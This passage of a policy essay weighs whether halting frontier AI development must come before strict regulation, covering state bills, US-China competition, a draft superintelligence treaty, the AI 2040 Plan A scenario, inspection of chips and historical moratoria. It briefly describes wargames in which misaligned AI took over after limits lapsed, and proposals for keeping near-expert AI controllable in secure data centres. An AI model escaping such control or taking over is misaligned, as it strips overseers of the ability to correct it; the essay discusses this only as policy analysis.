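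Because of the draft's 18-month delay, the limit on capability growth might not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

### What speed limits mean for the precondition argument

If California enacted SB 27 with a cap well below what companies now use, it would limit frontier development itself while the race continued. That would refute even the narrower claim that governments in a race will restrain AI products but not their development. The test would be fairly demanding because most of the leading American developers are based in California. A federal law would be even stronger evidence, since Congress has to worry about losing to China in a way that a state legislature does not.

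The bill's defeat would support the precondition argument if legislators rejected it for fear of losing the race, but not if they could not agree on how to define research. A law with a 60% cap and no audits would also support the argument, because it would suggest that governments in a race pass speed limits only when the limits don't slow anyone down.

Whether evasion of a strict limit is a reason to halt development first depends on how companies evade it. They can relabel capability research as safety work only when some research is allowed, so widespread relabelling would be a good reason to stop all research first. Hidden chips and research in other countries would undermine a halt just as much as a speed limit, and companies would have even more to gain from cheating under a halt.

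California may soon offer a more direct comparison. Legislators introduced SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium, on the same day that Becker introduced SB 27. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the day's package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. If a halt meets less resistance than other strict rules, SB 11 should get further than SB 27.

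## Whether the United States and China must agree first

An American limit on the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese companies, so Bessent and others object that any American halt or strict rule would hand the lead to China. The objection is strongest if AI systems take over AI research, because a country a few months behind might then never catch up, and no later agreement could restore its position. People who make this objection can think AI is extremely dangerous and still want a democracy to build the most powerful systems first.

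### How far one country can slow down alone

Recent estimates of the American lead range from four to nine months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

The American lead looks smaller as a percentage. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March. The ratings behind that figure come from people's votes between two models' answers, and a 2.7% gap means that voters preferred the American model about 56% of the time. These votes are a poor measure of performance on long research tasks, which matter most here. Comparisons of public models also leave out any models that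 companies use only internally.

If American companies slowed to half speed while Chinese companies kept their present pace, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month, so a four-month lead would last eight months.

| American speed | A 4-month lead lasts | A 9-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 4 months | 9 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 18 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 16 months | 36 months |

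A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay. By the time China catches up, American development is four or nine months behind where it would have been, depending on the row. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days fits within that limit, since Lifland expects it to delay automated AI research by about two months. A 15% cap on research compute would exceed the limit if Larsen and Dean are right that it would delay development by about a year. A country acting alone could not halt development for decades and stay ahead.

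### Whether slowing America also slows China

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo says the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is for the United States to slow its own. Chinese companies can see which American approaches work, as they could when Anthropic invested heavily in coding agents. They also train on American models' outputs, and Kokotajlo assumes Chinese intelligence services have penetrated all the American AI companies.

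If half of China's progress depended on American progress, the American lead would last twice as long as in the table, and the United States could delay for a total of 8 to 18 months without falling behind China. Kokotajlo proposes that American companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers. He guesses that this would slow them by 25% to 50% and let China catch up only a little.

The main weakness of this reply is that Chinese companies could still copy what American companies had already done. If they were six months behind, they would have six months of American results to copy, so an American slowdown might hardly affect them until they had nearly caught up. The slowdown would do more to stop them from pulling far ahead afterwards. DeepSeek's R1 model shows how quickly a Chinese company can follow. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released its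 first model trained to reason at length, and reportedly trained it for under $6 million, according to NIPP (2026), an American security think tank.

China may also come to depend less on American AI. American companies are trying to prevent distillation of their models, and Euronews notes that China has overtaken the United States in AI research citations and patents. Once Chinese models can do research, their makers will need fewer ideas from abroad.

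Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from American work. Kokotajlo is probably right about the direction of the effect, which makes a slowdown of several months less risky than it appears in the table. But the effect can't justify slowing down alone for ten years, and all the proposals for delays that long involve an agreement.

### A treaty to stop for decades

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such an agreement in November 2025. Its members would stop advancing towards superintelligence until they could build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and a technical body would run the inspections.

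The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. These limits are strict enough to prevent any company from training a model similar to DeepSeek's R1 by the same methods, because training R1 took about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone who owned a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would begin with the biggest clusters, because 100,000 H100s could reach the banned amount of training in less than three hours, while 16 would need two years. They would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth.

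The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a legal training run could achieve as much as one 27 times larger does today. Eventually ordinary computers would be dangerous, and inspectors would have to monitor those too.

A country could leave the treaty after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes. That threat might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against China or the United States, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war. To restrain those two, the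 treaty would have to rely mostly on each one's fear that the other would resume the race to superintelligence.

The authors admit that the political will for this treaty does not exist. They suggest reaching it in stages:

1. The two presidents make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs.
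3. Both countries negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to solve alignment and prepare society.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

An agreement between only the two leading countries would not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so the two would have to persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join.

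### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a rival design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the American government chooses wisely and other governments act in their own interests. In it, a deal would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

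The plan begins with a temporary stop. The two countries declare their data centres and train no new models while they negotiate. They then move their AI chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries could expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips.

When training resumes, companies have to publish their research, including algorithms, training methods and live records of what their research data centres are doing. They keep customers' conversations private and do not release model weights. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, who might miss a problem or let a company explain it away. Rival companies would also be watching and would have every reason to point out a competitor's dangerous work.

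China would gain access to American algorithms this way. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession and thinks it is part of why China might agree. In return, the United States would lock in its advantage in compute.

Both governments then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. People can probably still control such systems by keeping them in secure data centres and use them for several years of alignment research. If alignment takes longer, the second stop can last longer.

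Readers of the announcement objected that published research could help someone discover an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The authors reply that most progress under the plan is meant to come from larger training runs rather than new algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The objection still has some force, because the plan makes any dangerous discovery available to everyone at once.

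### Destroying compute if the deal fails

Under Plan A the world keeps building data centres, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month. Plan A therefore calls for each country to be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began.

One method is a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving a code from the rival country. Another is to build the new data centres where the rival could easily seize them, so in the scenario the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If Chinese troops advanced on the American site, its staff would destroy the chips to prevent China from taking them. Kokotajlo thinks such an advance is much less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on Virginia.

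Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, doubts that threatening to destroy a rival's data centres would work. A country that carried out the threat would probably lose its own data centres, and by then much of its economy may depend on them. A government might break the deal and bet that nobody would retaliate. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He wants retaliation to be so damaging to the country that retaliates that no government would use it in a trade dispute, but this also makes the threat less credible when a violation looks only moderately dangerous.

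Davidson would instead ban new data centres and allow algorithms to improve. If that deal collapsed, companies would need years to build more compute. Kokotajlo thinks the proposal is a reasonable alternative, but he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that developers could use spare compute on AI designs that are safer but less efficient.

The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it did happen, the risk of total catastrophe would be 15%.

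### Why Plan A's authors doubt a long halt

The AI Futures Project also considers a complete stop for decades, which it calls Plan S. Its main worry is that the agreement would not last. Arms control treaties have often collapsed within a few decades, and sometimes within a few years. If governments stopped all development and the deal then failed, companies would start racing again without having studied more advanced systems during the stop.

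Chips that inspectors never find are another reason. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute could match today's frontier in about four years. The AI Futures Project thinks such an effort would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, because researchers with so few chips would make discoveries slowly. Under Plan A, the legal projects could advance just fast enough to stay ahead of secret ones.

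Better technology would also make a long halt harder to enforce. Work that needs an enormous data centre today might one day be done on a university's computers, which governments could monitor only by very intrusive means.

Scher and colleagues partly answer this, since their treaty restricts the research that would make small clusters dangerous. Plan A's timetable is also long. It would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, and elections have ended versions of it in simulations. The AI Futures Project has run about ten exercises that began with the two countries agreeing in principle. These went better on average than exercises without an agreement, but in roughly two of them, the players limited compute without opening up research and made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

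The authors are not firmly opposed to a full stop. In the discussion below their announcement, they write that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if it proved easier to achieve and more stable. The choice therefore depends largely on a political forecast that Kokotajlo doubts anyone can make reliably.

### What inspectors would have to check

Both designs start with a census of AI chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can detect their power lines and heat. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, in case someone had converted one into a data centre.

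Satellites are of little use for finding clusters of a few hundred chips, so inspectors would have to find them through sales records, whistleblowers and the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The Chinese government might not know where they all are, and Kokotajlo fears that this could ruin a deal even if both sides wanted one. He would have the United States either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

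Once inspectors have found the chips, the difficulty depends on the limit.

| Limit | What inspectors need to know | What is hardest to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on training | Whether chips are training models or only running them | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Stop on training and research | The same, and what researchers are working on | Ideas that need little or no compute |
| Cap on compute per training run | How much compute each run has used | Runs split between sites, and better algorithms |
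| Safety standard | What a model can do and whether it is safe | Judgements that experts dispute |

A stop on all large-scale training is the easiest rule to check because inspectors only need to determine whether any such training is happening. That is becoming harder because, in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting practice problems, which can look much like serving customers.

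A compute cap requires inspectors to measure each training run as well. Under the 2025 draft treaty, they would also check that permitted runs used only approved methods, because a new algorithm could produce a more capable model with the same compute.

Safety standards are much harder for rival governments to agree on. Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company developing AI that keeps learning while it works, which American officials think is dangerous and Chinese officials don't. Plan A would solve the problem of secrecy by letting both sides examine the same research, but they could still disagree about what it meant.

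A halt loses its advantage if it has to last. A ban on training might be enough for a year or two, but after that governments would also need to restrict research, which would be harder to check than a compute cap. Scher and colleagues think checking is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview them. Interviews would probably expose a large secret programme, but would be much less likely to expose a small team with a good idea.

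Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think hidden projects make any agreement pointless. If a project with very few chips could soon reach superintelligence, the largest companies could reach it within months, and the present race is even more dangerous than it looks.

### What the governments have said

The United States and China are still near the beginning of the stages that Scher and colleagues describe. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that talks in Geneva in 2024 made no meaningful progress, and that Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Trump and Xi Jinping got a little further in Washington in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*) and planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz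 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They met less than two weeks after the American chief executives had called for a slower pace, but they did not commit to slowing down.

China had set out its terms before those calls, when its state broadcaster published two conditions around the start of September. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) discusses them in detail. The two sides would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to prove that its rules worked on its own companies before asking China to restrict anything. The broadcaster singled out Anthropic for criticism. In July, Xi had said that AI must always remain under human control.

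Observers disagree about what China wants. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university institute, want AI safety on the agenda of high-level meetings and describe China as open to dialogue. NIPP believes China's new international body for AI cooperation is a way for Beijing to write the rules. Kokotajlo suspects Chinese leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side. If so, they would have little reason to accept a slowdown now.

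The American position is to talk with China without slowing AI development. Before the September meeting, the US government suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to police themselves and share information about AI-directed cyberattacks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes officials discussing safeguards with China while Trump publicly rejected them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American belief in a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities, and that it has crowded out policy and cooperation. Even if that is right, each government now has to deal with a rival that thinks it is in a race.

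Britain has proposed broader principles. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these measures would directly slow development. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain is seeking agreement first, although it has no leading frontier company to restrain.

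### Keeping the lead in order to bargain

Some people would delay serious bargaining until democracies are safely ahead in AI. Scher and colleagues count Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* among the plans to race ahead while slowing opponents. In it, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly, deny its adversaries advanced chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation.

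Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a more institutional version. The United States and its allies would build frontier AI in a joint project and leave agreements with adversaries until the last of its five phases. A separate agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had approved their regulation of frontier AI.

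A lead helps in bargaining. Kokotajlo thinks China is more likely to want a deal once its leaders conclude that American compute will keep them behind. But a country that is ahead has less reason to want a deal, so he guesses that the United States is less likely than China to agree. Racing to extend the lead also uses up the time an agreement is meant to provide, while the number of chips inspectors must find keeps growing. The most useful lead to keep is therefore the one in compute, which doesn't require American companies to train new models as fast as they can.

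### Which should come first

Kokotajlo now regrets that Plan A put the agreement with China before serious American regulation. He thinks China would take American negotiators more seriously if the United States had already imposed costly rules on its own companies. He also thinks the United States would benefit from those rules even if the talks were slow.

One of China's stated conditions is that American rules must work on American companies first, which supports starting with domestic rules. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already gone a long way towards meeting this condition. The government has held back American models while leaving Chinese ones alone, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Belfield also starts with domestic rules, which an international agency would later harmonise and monitor. Trained inspectors,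 compute audits and reports on data centres would all help check compliance with a treaty.

The best argument against the United States acting before China does is that it would give away something it could have traded. China might welcome the slowdown and offer nothing in return. Congress could reduce that risk by passing a limit that loosens after a year unless China adopts a comparable one. The limit would also have to delay American developers by less than their lead over China, which rules out a long halt but not testing, audits, a power to block models, or a wait of two or three months.

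Domestic rules and talks should therefore begin together, with the rules taking effect first. A slowdown of several years would need an agreement first, because the United States could not sustain one alone without giving up its lead. Such an agreement needs preparation, and Alexander expects the technology for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to get ready. In July, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, which would leave barely enough time even if preparations began now. Lifland and colleagues report a more recent forecast of his, that AI would outperform human AI researchers by May 2027. In that case, only domestic rules could take effect in time.

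## What earlier moratoria did for regulation

Nobody has halted frontier AI development, but scientists and governments have halted other dangerous work. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958, biologists stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, and the US government stopped funding some virus research in 2014. Governments have also imposed strict rules on medicines, aircraft and ozone-depleting chemicals without stopping those industries first. If strict regulation generally requires a halt first, the fields that halted should have the strictest rules.

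### Genetic engineering, 1974 to 1981

By 1973 biologists could put recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that they might accidentally create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria types of antibiotic resistance that their species lacked, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria.

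The letter also called for a conference to decide what should happen next. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and most agreed the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the vast majority of the American work, issued the guidelines in summer 1976. As the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains, the guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. The riskiest permitted work needed airlocks and showers, and some experiments had to use weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

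The NIH could withhold money from researchers who disobeyed its guidelines, but the guidelines were not law and did not bind private companies. The Congress of 1977 and 1978 had 12 bills to regulate the research, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, considers it a success that the country avoided restrictive legislation, and thinks the scientists gained the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. If Berg is right, the moratorium made a strict federal law less likely.

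Very little money was at stake when Berg's group wrote its letter, but that soon changed. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976. By 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin. Researchers at one of them, in San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and kept studying the results after they discovered the breach. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech avoided the guidelines legally by building artificial genes, which the guidelines did not cover.

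Berg writes that everyone observed the moratorium. But according to *Restricting dangerous research*, a review of earlier limits on science, Soviet scientists continued recombinant DNA experiments during the pause, soon after their government had launched a secret biological weapons programme. Even in the United States, Fredrickson recalls, the voluntary agreements were becoming less effective at restraining scientists by the time the NIH issued its guidelines.

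Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, went further than the federal government. In the summer of 1976 its city council banned all recombinant DNA research for three months, and later extended the ban by four more, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The city then adopted rules that went beyond the NIH's, and in 1981 extended them to private companies (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). This is the clearest example of a binding halt leading to binding rules. It also shows that a government will sometimes restrain its own researchers even when their rivals are free to continue, as laboratories outside Cambridge were.

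### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The nuclear testing moratorium involved much higher stakes. The United States and the Soviet Union were competing to build better bombs, and each believed its survival might depend on them. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that both suspended testing from November 1958 to September 1961 while they negotiated a permanent ban.

The talks stalled over inspections. Other countries could detect the fallout from tests in the atmosphere. But a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy and discover that the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many weapons it could deliver. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the Soviets wanted to agree on a treaty first and work out the inspections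 later. Meanwhile France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Almost three years without tests had not produced a treaty. Public fear of fallout grew after testing resumed, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits that fear with finally forcing the governments to negotiate a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders another reason to reach an agreement.

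The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. It needed no inspectors because each side could detect such tests with its own instruments. The treaty was binding and greatly reduced fallout. But it allowed underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before.

The moratorium on nuclear testing may still have helped regulation. Three years of talks showed both governments that a complete ban would fail over inspections, though negotiators could have learned this while testing continued. In September 1961, President Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed banning only atmospheric tests.

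### Virus research, 2012 to 2025

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 scientists revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers in the field voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year.

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful, or more contagious among mammals through respiratory droplets. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that the pause's "explicit goal" was to develop a new federal policy. In December 2017 the department published a review framework, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) notes that the framework was a condition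 for lifting the pause.

Of the three halts, this one came closest to going as planned. The government stopped the work, wrote a rule and let the work resume. But it was also the easiest to arrange, because the government was paying for the research and few companies stood to lose money.

The resulting rule was narrow. A panel of experts had to assess the risks, benefits and ethics of certain proposals before HHS could fund them, but privately funded research was exempt. The review group examined only four projects while the framework was active, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*. After the Covid-19 pandemic, critics argued that both the pause and the framework should have covered an American-funded project on bat coronaviruses involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH replied that the project had not met the criteria for either, according to the Congressional Research Service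 (2025). In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on funding dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

### Medicines, aircraft and the ozone layer

Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, while companies went on developing and selling medicines. Until then, a company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its distributor for more evidence. The new law required evidence that drugs worked, FDA approval before any sale, and federal oversight of experiments on people. The FDA also had more than 3,000 older drugs reviewed and found about 1,000 ineffective. Most of the 3,000 stayed on sale during the review.

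Dozens of companies were competing for billions of dollars. The law did not put American firms at a disadvantage at home, because foreign firms had to pass the same tests to sell in the United States.

Civil aviation had strict rules almost from the start. In 1926, when airlines were still tiny, Congress required federal certificates for aircraft and licences for pilots. Aircraft makers had asked for regulation because crashes were scaring away passengers and investors. Breaches of these rules are hard to conceal for long because a crash is almost impossible to hide.

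Governments have sometimes grounded a single model, as the United States did with Boeing's 737 MAX, while the rest of the industry carried on. In 1952 Britain's Comet became the first jet airliner in service, years ahead of any American rival. After two Comets broke up in flight within three months in 1954, the British government withdrew the plane's certificate. A redesigned Comet returned in 1958, the same month that Boeing's 707 entered service. The 707 went on to outsell the Comet several times over, and the British manufacturer lost ground, much as supporters of the precondition argument would predict.

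The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a strict international rule made without first halting production. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without waiting for other countries. The original protocol required countries to halve their production by the end of the century, and factories kept running under a falling limit. Later amendments required a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

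The Montreal Protocol dealt with competition by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and by giving poorer members more time and money. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, it hoped to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would also bind its European rivals. Countries report how much they produce and trade, and scientists can check the totals by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

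### The six cases side by side

| Case | Halt first? | Who competed | What was at stake | How others checked | Resulting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, voluntary, 7 months | University laboratories, later start-ups | Scientific credit, then drug profits | Publications and NIH funding | Weak: conditions on grants |
| Nuclear tests | Yes, informal, almost 3 years | United States and Soviet Union | National survival | Fallout and earthquake detectors | Binding, but allowed underground tests |
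| Virus research | Yes, on federal funding, 3 years | A small number of laboratories | Grants and publications | Review of grant proposals | Narrow: expert review before federal funding |
| Medicines | No | Dozens of companies | Billions of dollars | Trial data and inspections | Strong: no sale without approval |
| Civil aviation | No, only single models | Manufacturers backed by governments | Billions of dollars and national prestige | Certification and crash investigations | Strong: no flights without a certificate |
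| Ozone-depleting chemicals | No | Chemical companies in several countries | A small share of producers' revenue | Production reports and air measurements | Strong: almost complete phase-out |

Contrary to the precondition argument, the strongest rules came in the fields that never had a general halt. This doesn't show that halts weaken rules, because the fields faced different kinds of danger. Biologists halted their work because of harm that might happen, and later evidence suggested that the danger from recombinant DNA was small, so strict rules would have been a mistake. The rules on medicines and aircraft followed deaths that everyone could see. Frontier AI resembles recombinant DNA research in that its worst dangers are still predictions, but it already has paying customers and powerful companies, as medicine and aviation did.

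### What made the halts possible

Only a few parties had to agree to each halt. One agency funded most of the virus research, and two superpowers did nearly all the nuclear testing. Frontier AI is fairly similar in this respect because it has only a few leading companies.

Frontier AI differs most in how much money is involved. Berg doubted in 2004 that another Asilomar would succeed on issues "beset with economic self-interest". *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that a follow-up meeting in 2000, which many of the original organisers attended, concluded that commercial interests in genetics had by then made it hard to trust scientists to regulate themselves. Companies that investors value at over a trillion dollars would have to give up far more in an AI halt. The nuclear moratorium shows that rivals can stop for a while even when the stakes are enormous, but those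 rivals were governments, with no shareholders to satisfy.

Both superpowers could also see most of what they had agreed to stop. The Biological Weapons Convention had no reliable checks, and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make such weapons for two decades. AI falls between these cases, because large data centres are visible but the work inside them is not. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which supports a global halt, acknowledges that no historical analogy is perfect and that AI may need closer monitoring than other technologies, because the same chips have many harmless uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, one of which argues that inspectors could manage the problem by concentrating on chips.

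The two halts that led directly to rules also had an agreed way to end. Berg's letter called for a conference, and the virus pause was to last until the government had a new policy. The nuclear moratorium began with a one-year term but continued without an agreed end until one side broke it. Three cases are too few to prove much, but they favour a pause with conditions for ending it over an open-ended halt.

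Rivals may also disagree about who should make concessions first. In 1946 the United States offered to surrender its nuclear weapons under the Baruch Plan, but only once international controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Hatz cites research concluding that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could object to an AI halt for the same reason if the halt left the United States ahead.

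The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is more hopeful about restraint in general. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. Some of these projects needed long development for uncertain returns, with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, and some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. Maas thinks AI has fewer of these features, so restraint is less likely. AI companies can sell each new model, which helps pay for the next one.

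### How far six cases can settle the question

People tend to choose the precedent that suits them. A historian told Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways. The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in 2017 to draw up principles for AI, six years before its letter calling for a pause. Amodei, who opposes a halt, prefers the example of aviation. Aidinoff and Kaiser warn policymakers in *We've Been Here Before* against relying on a single historical episode. They recommend comparing several and considering how each differs from AI.

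All six cases ended in some kind of rule, so the comparison leaves out halts that led to nothing and industries that governments never managed to regulate. If social media replaced aviation in the table, regulating without a halt would look much less promising. Maas adds that historians overlook technologies that nobody built, because they leave few records. Nobody can know, either, whether Congress would have passed a law if Berg had not written his 1974 letter.

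The cases show that strict rules don't always require a halt first, but they don't show how likely such rules are in a race like the one in AI. People who argue that a halt must come first can reply that no drug company expected one new product to put it permanently ahead, and that CFC producers had substitutes to sell.

Limits on nuclear testing are the closest precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because two hostile powers were competing for an advantage each considered vital. They stopped the tests both could detect and continued testing underground. An AI treaty that banned only the largest training runs could likewise shift the competition to developing better algorithms.

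## Whether a pause would make later rules better or worse

A pause in AI development would not by itself produce good rules, although the case for stopping first depends on good rules following. The nuclear powers once stopped testing for almost three years without agreeing on a treaty. Whether an AI pause would do better depends on how people used the time and how the pause ended.

### What officials and researchers could do with the time

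Regulators need time to hire people and write tests. The SAFE AI Act, for example, allows 18 months before most of it takes effect. If development stopped, the new evaluators could spend those months writing tests for models that would still be the most capable when the tests were ready.

Safety researchers would also benefit from a fixed set of models. According to one tester, some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. In early 2026, Anthropic released two frontier models only about two months apart. At that pace, researchers may be starting on a new model just as they begin to understand the old one.

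A halt would also show whether governments can control the pace of AI development. Officials would have to count chips, read companies' compute records and catch anyone who cheated, and they would need the same skills later to enforce a limit on how fast companies develop AI. But if a company broke the halt and nobody noticed for months, legislators would have less reason to trust inspectors with a more complicated rule.

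Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have given researchers little to study, but he calls the current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He also wants the public to have more time to debate how society should use AI. He concludes that companies should slow down, not that they should stop. But this argument supports a pause at least as well, because researchers can keep studying today's models even if no new ones arrive.

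### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

A few months after the 2023 open letter, two economists at MIT gave a formal reason for going slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. At first nobody knows whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. An industry should switch when

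gain from using the new technology now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so industries where little can go wrong should switch early and the others should wait.

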